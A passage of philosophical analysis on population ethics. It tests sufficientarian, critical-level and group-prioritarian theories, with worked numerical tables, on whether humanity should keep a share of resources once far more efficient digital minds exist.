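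Some philosophers think it is right to help as many as possible in an emergency. If a lifeboat has enough food to keep only some of its passengers alive, dividing it equally could kill them all. *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* compares sufficientarianism with Chung's "prospect utilitarianism", which uses individual utility functions modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. Chung claims that his view handles lifeboats correctly because it always maximises the number of people who have enough. If the lifeboat held one human and a million digital minds who each needed a thousandth as much food, maximising that number would mean letting the human starve.

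### Where should the threshold lie?

Crisp thinks that having one's needs met is too low a threshold for having enough. In a society where most people are wealthy and flourishing, he thinks compassion would favour some transfers to a very poor minority even if all the minority's needs were met. Humans whose needs are met could be in the same position in a world of blissful digital minds.

A higher threshold protects a better human life, but it also extends absolute priority to more digital minds and means that more resources are needed for everyone to have enough. If the threshold were 20,000, minds at 10,000 would also be below it. No one in the example would then have enough, so Crisp's view would work just like ordinary prioritarianism.

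A single threshold is also hard to apply to very different kinds of being. Crisp imagines a thousand humans in considerable pain at a welfare level of 6 and a contented dog at 3. We can either relieve the humans' pain, raising each of them to 20, or give the dog better biscuits, raising it to 4. If the threshold is 5, the dog has absolute priority. Digital minds too simple ever to reach the threshold would have the same priority. If someone made enough of them, humans might have to give up everything above the threshold to provide these minds with similarly small benefits.

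Kyllönen's *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* instead proposes a threshold that depends on what flourishing is for a given species. The dog could then already have enough. But if flourishing for some digital mind starts at 20,000, such a mind at 10,000 would not have enough and would take absolute priority over a human at 50. As with well-being relative to capacity, humans fare better against simpler minds but worse against those with greater capacities.

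Kyllönen adds a second threshold, which a population meets when it is large and viable enough for its present and future members to flourish. Unlike a threshold for individuals, this could count in favour of having more humans. But the account is about threatened species, and extending it to digital minds might require a viable population of each kind of mind that engineers invent.

### Casal's objection and the sharp cut-off

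The philosopher Paula Casal distinguishes two claims that sufficientarians make. The *positive thesis* is that people living above a certain threshold is important. The *negative thesis* is that certain other distributive requirements are irrelevant. Farrelly (2007) reports in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

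The negative thesis leaves humans very exposed above the threshold. If a human falls from 100 to 51 and a digital mind rises from 10,000 to 10,049, the change is neither better nor worse on Crisp's view with a threshold of 50. On the same view, the change is an improvement if the digital mind gains any more.

Holtug's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, concerns how long people live. In the example, half the population lives for 300 years and the other half for 100, which is just enough, and all the years are equally good. A life-prolonging drug could instead give everyone 200 years, with the same total well-being. A sufficientarian of Crisp's kind is indifferent between the two distributions, but Holtug thinks the equal one is better. On Crisp's view, a human who lives 100 years would likewise have no stronger claim to another good year than a digital mind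 that lives 10,000 subjective years.

Sufficientarians could respond by keeping absolute priority below the threshold and giving ordinary priority to the worse-off above it. The second score would then apply g to well-being above the threshold instead of simply adding it up. With ε = 2 for that score, the human would get the larger of the two figures in each row of the earlier resources table. This combination protects existing humans better than sufficiency or priority alone, as long as there is enough for everyone. *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (2017) discusses Liam Shields's related proposal that our reasons to benefit people change when they reach the threshold but need not disappear.

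None of this removes the sharp cut-off. Crisp gives an example with a threshold of 25, where one person is at 22 and everyone else is at 26. His principle ranks raising the first person to 24 above raising all the others to 100, however many there are. Crisp thinks this is less implausible than it seems, because there is a special reason to benefit someone who still calls for compassion. He also excludes trivial benefits, so giving the worst-off person a chocolate would not have this priority. But that adds a second cut-off, between trivial benefits and the smallest ones that count.

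Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes the basic idea of sufficiency more cautiously, as giving at least some priority to those below the threshold. This allows the priority to fade smoothly as people approach the threshold. For example, a unit of well-being for someone at a level w below 50 could count 50/w times as much as a unit for someone above 50. This removes the jump at the threshold but gives humans little protection. A human at 40 would get a weight of only 1.25, and a human would have to be below 0.05 to outweigh a digital mind that gets 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources. The view's strong protection therefore depends on the implausible jump at the threshold.

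### Creating minds who would have enough

When the population is fixed, maximising the number of beings who have enough is the same as minimising the number who do not. They differ when we can create new beings, as these five possible worlds illustrate.

| World | Number who have enough | Total shortfall | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans at 100 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 99 humans at 100 and one at 40 | 99 | 10 | 9,940 |
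| 1,000 digital minds at 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 digital minds at 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we judge worlds by how many individuals have enough, either digital world is better than either human world. The digital minds don't have to be happier than the humans, since a thousand minds at 50 count for as much as a thousand at 10,000.

Minimising shortfall seems more neutral, because it doesn't matter whether the beings who have enough are human or digital. But it also gives no reason to prefer the first human world, and if we break ties by total well-being, the happier digital world ranks higher.

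The second human world is probably more realistic, since illness and accidents leave some people without enough in any large human population. Its shortfall of 10 makes it worse than both digital worlds and an empty world. If engineers could ensure that every digital mind had enough, the shortfall view would favour replacement even without a tie-break. If they couldn't, it would favour whichever population had the smaller shortfall, but an empty world would still be better than either.

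Crisp's two scores give a different answer, because the first score includes well-being up to the threshold. If we extend the formula to populations of different sizes and let g be the square root, one human can add at most 7.07 to the first score, while eight digital minds with a well-being of 1 each add 8 in total. Since the first score always takes precedence, eight digital lives barely worth living would be better than one human life, however happy.

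### Critical levels and thresholds

Bossert and colleagues avoid this result by separating the question of when someone has enough from the question of when adding someone makes the world better, which sufficientarians often treat as the same question. Their theory, *generalised critical-level sufficientarianism*, uses a threshold T for the first and a critical level c for the second.

contribution of a life below T = g(w) − L

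contribution of a life at or above T = g(w) − g(c)

L is a constant at least as high as any value g takes below the threshold T, so a life below T never makes a positive contribution. We first compare the sums for lives below T, and use the sums for the other lives only to break ties.

They prove that the critical level c can't be lower than the threshold T. Suppose T is 50 and c is 30, so that adding someone at 30 makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding someone at 40 must then be an improvement. Because 40 is below the threshold, this improvement takes absolute priority over everything above the threshold. So a world with people at 30, 40 and 60 would be better than one with people at 30, 60 and 60. That can't be right, because the second world is better for one person and worse for nobody.

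The next table shows the effect of adding beings to a world where everyone has enough. The threshold is 50 and the critical level is 60. The figures use the square root of well-being below the threshold, with L at √50, and plain well-being above it.

| Beings added | Sum below the threshold | Sum at or above the threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human at 100 | 0 | 40 | Better |
| One human at 55 | 0 | −5 | Worse |
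| One human at 40 | −0.75 | 0 | Worse |
| Ten digital minds at 10,000 | 0 | 99,400 | Better |
| Ten digital minds at 10,000 and one at 40 | −0.75 | 99,400 | Worse |
| A thousand digital minds at 1 | −6,071 | 0 | Worse |

This theory rejects creating crowds of barely happy minds, so it avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also rejects a large project to create blissful minds if even one of them would have a welfare level of 40. But it applies the same strict standard to human births, and it ranks ten digital minds at 10,000 above one human at 100.

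On these figures, the theory also implies the monstrous conclusion. Stroppa notes in *The Monstrous Conclusion* that critical levels do nothing to prevent it. A hundred billion humans at 100 contribute 4 trillion, so a lone mind with well-being slightly above 4 trillion would be better. If one of those humans were at 40, any lone mind with enough would be better.

Setting the threshold above the neutral level also leads to Gustaf Arrhenius's *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people with lives worse than nothing can be better than adding people with lives worth living. If the threshold is 50, a tormented digital mind at −10 falls 60 short, while seven humans at 40 each fall 70 short in total, so adding the humans is worse on a plain shortfall measure. Giving priority to the worse-off below the threshold raises the number of humans needed for this result, but some number is always enough.

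Bossert and colleagues show that their theory avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion only if the threshold for "enough" is exactly at the neutral level and the critical level is above it. With that threshold, anyone whose life is worth living has enough, so an existing human at welfare level 10 would lose all priority over digital minds at 10,000. The version of the theory that best handles new lives therefore protects existing humans the least.

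The later paper *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) uses "threshold" in a different sense, for the margin by which one population's value must exceed another's to count as better. Within that margin, populations of different sizes may be incomparable. With a critical level of 60, replacing a human at 100 with ten minds at 10,000 raises the critical-level total by 99,360. A fixed margin of 200,000 would make this swap neither better nor worse, but three such swaps at once would exceed the margin and count as an improvement.

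A margin of 12,000 for each additional being would block the swap at any scale, because each human replaced adds nine beings and so raises the required margin by 108,000. But no margin applies when the two populations are the same size. Total well-being alone then decides the comparison, so replacing each human with a single happier digital mind would still be an improvement.

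## Could priority for groups justify reserving a share for humanity?

Most of the theories so far evaluate a population by its individual members, so the loss of the last human can be an improvement if enough happier minds replace them. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) proposes giving priority to worse-off groups instead. Hong formulated the principle of beneficent replacement, on which replacing one happy human with ten far happier digital minds always makes the world better, and designed the theory to reject it.

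Hong allows that there may be good reasons, unrelated to well-being, not to replace humanity. But people who think only well-being matters might conclude that they have a duty to replace humanity, and Hong wants an argument that would persuade them too.

### Adding up groups

Group prioritarians first work out the total well-being of all humans and, separately, of all digital minds. They then apply the weighting function to each total:

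value of an outcome = g(total well-being of humans) + g(total well-being of digital minds)

A further unit of well-being therefore counts for less the more the recipient's group already has, however well or badly off the recipient is.

Hong supports this idea with three cases. In the first, two equally well-off and qualified people apply for a job, and it seems better to hire the one from a historically marginalised group. In the second, one group oppressed another in the past, and although the two are now equally well off, it seems better to move some well-being to the group that suffered. In the third, a new mall would give each of 1,000 humans one extra unit of well-being a year, but would destroy the habitat of 100 polar bears, each of which would have had five units a year. The mall would add 1,000 units a year and remove only 500, yet it may seem wrong to build it.

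People often explain such judgements by saying that diversity, justice or biodiversity matters in itself. Hong instead explains all three judgements by fairness between groups. The polar bear case adds little support for this explanation because, as Hong acknowledges, ordinary prioritarians can reach the same judgement. If each human starts at 50 units a year and g is the square root function, the bears' loss counts for 224 and the humans' gain for 70. The other two cases are better evidence, since ordinary prioritarians have no reason to favour one of two people who are equally well off.

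### How much worse is a world without humans?

Because the theory treats each group like a single individual, the earlier results for one human and one digital mind also apply to groups. If digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, the best share for humans is about 0.1 per cent if g is a square root and half if g is a logarithm.

These shares don't depend on how many digital minds there are. Humans therefore do much better than under ordinary logarithmic prioritarianism, where a million digital minds per human reduced the human share from half to 0.0001 per cent.

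The table shows how the theory ranks different ways of dividing 100 units of resources.

| Humans' share | Total well-being | Score with a square root | Score with a logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10 | No finite value |
| 50% | 50,050 | 230.68 | 14.73 |
| 1% | 99,001 | 315.64 | 11.50 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 316.39 | 9.21 |
| 0.01% | 99,990 | 316.31 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 100,000 | 316.23 | No finite value |

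With the square root, full replacement scores only about 0.05 per cent lower than the best split. An all-digital world could make up the difference by producing 0.1 per cent more well-being. If keeping humans brought even a one in 1,900 risk of losing everything, someone maximising the expected score would prefer to replace them. Giving all the resources to humans would lose 97 per cent of the score.

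Under the square-root version, giving humans more than about 0.4 per cent of the resources is also worse than having no humans at all. Suppose again that a world has only 100 humans, and ten digital minds replace each of them in turn. The last human uses 1 per cent of the resources, so replacing even that human is an improvement. Replacing the last human makes things worse only if the original population contained at least 251 humans. With an original population of eight billion, the best number of humans to keep would be about eight million, if each still used as many resources as before.

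Replacement scores much worse under the logarithm, because the score falls without limit as the human total approaches zero. But the best split then produces only about half as much well-being as an all-digital world.

In this model, the best human share depends heavily on whether we add up well-being within each group as utilitarians or as prioritarians do, although Hong says that not much depends on this choice. If we add up square roots within each group and then take the square root of each sum, the best human share is about 9 per cent when there are as many digital minds as humans. It falls to 0.1 per cent when there are a million digital minds per human, so the share again depends on the relative size of the two groups.

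### Creating a new group

The formula compares ways of dividing resources between groups that both exist. For choices about whether to create a group, Hong adds the *strong group-affecting principle*, under which worlds that contain different groups are incomparable.

Without some such principle, merely dividing people into separate groups could count as improving the world. Suppose a single group has a total well-being of 1,000, and oppression turns its bald members into a separate group. The bald members' total falls from 500 to 490, but the score rises from √1,000 = 31.6 to √500 + √490 = 44.5.

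The principle blocks this result but has serious drawbacks. Hong accepts that, on this principle, forming a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either. The principle also prevents us from comparing a world of humans alone with one where humans live alongside digital minds. Creating digital minds would therefore not make the world better even if they doubled every human's well-being, or worse even if the digital minds all lived in torment.

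The principle allows some comparisons that strong person-affecting views rule out. Hong distinguishes three futures: humans remain alone, humans and digital minds coexist, or digital minds replace humans. Humans already exist, so all three contain the human group, even if it later dies out. Only the last two also contain digital minds, so we can compare them with each other but not with the first. Once digital minds exist, it would therefore be worse for humanity to die out than to keep its best share. But if the only options were to remain alone or to be replaced, the theory would not rank replacement as worse.

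A weaker principle would treat the effects on groups as one consideration among several. It would allow us to say that oppression and torment make the world worse, but gains in total well-being might then outweigh the loss of humanity. Hong prefers the strong principle "in the interests of humanity". Those interests give us a reason to hope that the principle is true, but little evidence for it.

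An opponent could also say that each batch of ten digital minds forms a new group. Each swap would then be incomparable with the world before it, and so not worse. Hong replies that this is unrealistic, because we would have to treat every batch in a completely different way socially. That seems right for batches of ten. But Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to come in many varieties, some of which would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. It may be natural to count some of these as separate groups.

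### Which groups count?

The human share depends heavily on how we draw the boundaries between groups. Suppose all the groups already exist and every kind of digital mind is 1,000 times as efficient as humans.

| Groups | Humans' share with a square root | Humans' share with a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and digital minds | 0.1% | 50% |
| Humans and ten kinds of digital mind | 0.01% | 9% |
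| Ten groups of humans and one of digital minds | 1% | 91% |
| Everyone in one group | 0% | 0% |

By Hong's rule of thumb, a feature defines a relevant group if it helps explain vast differences in well-being. Race and gender can meet this test, but having a surname that begins with K does not. The difference between humans and super-beneficiaries easily meets it.

Cantonese speakers in China might be owed schools and news channels in their language even if they are as well off as the majority. Hong thinks that humans might likewise be owed human schools and planets they can live on, even if the digital minds around them are no happier than they are.

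The rule could allow too many groups. Suppose Bob's group consists of everyone with exactly the same well-being as Bob. If nobody else has that level, Bob is a group of one. If the same is true of everyone, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism.

Hong replies with a comparison to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. On Lewis's theory, such a claim is true if it holds in the relevant worlds most similar to ours. Suppose the president had pressed the nuclear button during the Korean War. A world where the button malfunctioned may seem more like ours than one where a bomb went off, but we don't conclude that the button would have malfunctioned. We use our judgements about such cases to decide which similarities matter. Hong thinks we should similarly use our judgements about distribution to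 decide which groups matter, and nobody thinks Bob deserves priority for being in a minority of one.

This reply deals with Bob, but it makes the theory less useful in an argument about replacement. Someone who sees no reason to favour humans over happier minds can use the same method to conclude that humans are not a relevant group.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like endorsing a doctrine of racial supremacy. Group prioritarians have a partial answer, because they favour whichever group has less. But digital minds might benefit first. If g is the square root function, and there are eight billion humans and one digital mind, each with a well-being of 100, a unit of well-being for the digital mind would count about 89,000 times as much as a unit for a human. Humans would get priority only once the digital minds' total well-being exceeded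 theirs.

A different problem arises when people change groups. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) criticises a theory that adds up the average well-being of each generation. It shows that moving one person's birth to a later period can raise the averages of both periods even if everyone's life gets worse. Something similar can happen with group totals. Suppose Ben can upload his mind to a computer, but everyone will lose a tenth of their well-being if he does.

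| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Existing digital mind | Human total | Digital total | Square-root score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben stays biological | 100 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 15.1 |
| Ben uploads | 90 | 90 | 0.9 | 90 | 90.9 | 19.0 |

The same three individuals and the same two groups exist in both outcomes, so Hong's principle allows the comparison. The second outcome scores higher even though it is worse for everyone. Hong could avoid this by saying that Ben remains part of the human group after he uploads, but the same problem would arise wherever people can move between relevant groups.

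Tarsney and colleagues think their case reveals the deeper mistake of treating generations as having interests apart from those of their members. They allow that clubs, parties and corporations might matter in their own right because they are organised. Humanity as a whole is much less organised than a corporation.

### Ancient Egyptians and neglected masses

Group prioritarians also face a version of Parfit's objection that the well-being of ancient Egyptians cannot be relevant to what we should do now. Suppose Asim is Egyptian, Brandon is not, and they are equally well off. If a golden age in ancient Egypt left Egyptians with a higher total well-being than everyone else, group prioritarianism implies that it would be better to give a chocolate bar to Brandon than to Asim. Hong replies that the theory at least doesn't imply that giving the chocolate to either of them makes things worse.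 Hong also considers sensitivity to history an advantage, because the point of reparations is to compensate for past injustice.

But the formula depends only on how much well-being a group has had. If one group's ancestors lost well-being through slavery and another's lost the same amount through bad harvests, the two groups get equal priority.

Counting past well-being also weakens humanity's claim, because humans have a long history and digital minds do not. Hong's worked example leaves past well-being out. If we include it, the square-root version gives humans new resources only if their past well-being is less than a thousandth of what they could get from all the resources available. Roughly a hundred billion humans have lived. If their lives were as good on average as future human lives, humans should get new resources only if there are enough for more than 100 trillion human lives.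 An interstellar civilisation could easily have that much, but an economy confined to Earth might not.

Hong finds another case more worrying. In it, a few royals are extremely well off, while the masses, who are enormously numerous, have lives barely worth living. We can either double the well-being of everyone in the masses or create one more royal whose life is just okay. If the masses are numerous enough and g flattens quickly enough, the theory favours creating the royal.

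Hong's two example functions largely avoid this result. With a square root, doubling the masses' well-being counts for more the larger their total is. With a logarithm, adding the new royal counts for more than doubling the masses' well-being only if it more than doubles the royals' total. The problem arises with functions that give stronger priority, such as −1/w.

However, both functions have trouble with a more realistic case. Suppose an oppressed majority of 20 million people are at 10 each and a privileged minority of one million are at 100 each. The majority's total is 200 million and the minority's is 100 million, so on both functions an equal benefit does more good if it goes to someone in the minority. In a version of Hong's job case with these groups, the privileged applicant should therefore get the job.

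In one reply, Hong measures a group's well-being using a method that the philosopher Thomas Hurka defended, which gives average well-being more weight as the group grows. On this measure, a vast group of barely happy people could count as badly off.

Hong's other reply is to accept the result, because humans are like the royals when compared with insects. A theory that always favoured the masses might require humans to give everything to insects, while one that always favoured the few might require them to give everything to digital minds. The first danger already arises for some existing views. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review three books on what we owe to animals and artificial beings, and think the books' own arguments may support giving humans much lower priority than their authors recommend.

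### Three policies and a bargain

Shulman and Bostrom's case for a human share doesn't depend on a theory of distribution. Their compromise gives humans 0.01 per cent of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, while ordinary humans might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything.

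Both sides should therefore prefer C to a coin toss between A and B. If each side sees no value in the other's favourite policy, humans should take C unless their chance of getting A is above 90 per cent, and utilitarians should take it unless their chance of getting B is above 99.99 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom defend C as a bargain, as a hedge against moral error, as a way to respect people's different moral views, and as practical politics. They would also include measures to prevent extreme suffering, even if this left humans somewhat worse off, because people with very different values want to avoid such suffering.

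Hong points out that if digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the square-root version recommends the split in policy C. But this is little more than a coincidence, because the share it gives humans depends on how efficient digital minds are, while the share in the bargain depends on how much humans need to be nearly satisfied. If digital minds were a million times as efficient, the square-root version would give humans only 0.0001 per cent.

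Hong also assumes that human well-being is proportional to resources. Policy C would then be only 0.01 per cent as good for humans as A, so they should prefer even a 1 per cent chance of getting everything to C. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that humans would do almost as well with a tiny share, the bargain is much more attractive and group prioritarianism counts more strongly against replacement. Suppose humans get 90 units of well-being from 0.01 per cent of resources and 100 from all of them, and the other figures stay the same. With a square-root g, Policy C scores 325.7 and full replacement is about 2.9 per cent worse.

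Group priority and the bargain also support a human share in different circumstances. Group prioritarians can say that a world where humans keep a share is better even if humans have no power to demand one, but they can't use their theory to decide whether to create digital minds. The bargain gives humans a reason to settle the terms before they create digital minds, while they still have something to offer. But it doesn't imply that a world with humans is better, and someone who became certain of total utilitarianism would no longer need to hedge.

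A guest commentary in AI Frontiers objects that policy C leaves humans in a terrarium while AIs get the cosmos. It also argues that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee such a split, and that utilitarians who had to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. This second objection also counts against the square-root version of group prioritarianism, which implies giving up humanity to avoid a very small risk to digital minds.

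The commentary recommends Eigenism, a view on which each individual should weight others' well-being by how closely connected they are to that individual. *Eigenism* (2026) includes a prioritarian variant, which applies a flattening function to each being's well-being before multiplying it by connectedness. This weighting could give humans a reason to favour other humans without treating humanity as a single unit. But digital minds could have a similar reason to favour one another, so the two sides might rank the same outcomes differently. Shulman and Bostrom also note, in discussing preferences for members of one's own community, that people may have closer ties to AI advisers and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

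A post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a deal that divides space instead of a stock of resources. Current values would govern the region around us, while people or AIs would use distant regions to produce as much value as possible.

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is maintaining any such deal once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. One idea is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They compare this to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they worry that engineering minds to consent may be wrong, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. Digital minds who accepted group prioritarianism would have a moral reason of their own to preserve the human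 share, although that reason would be weak on the square-root version.
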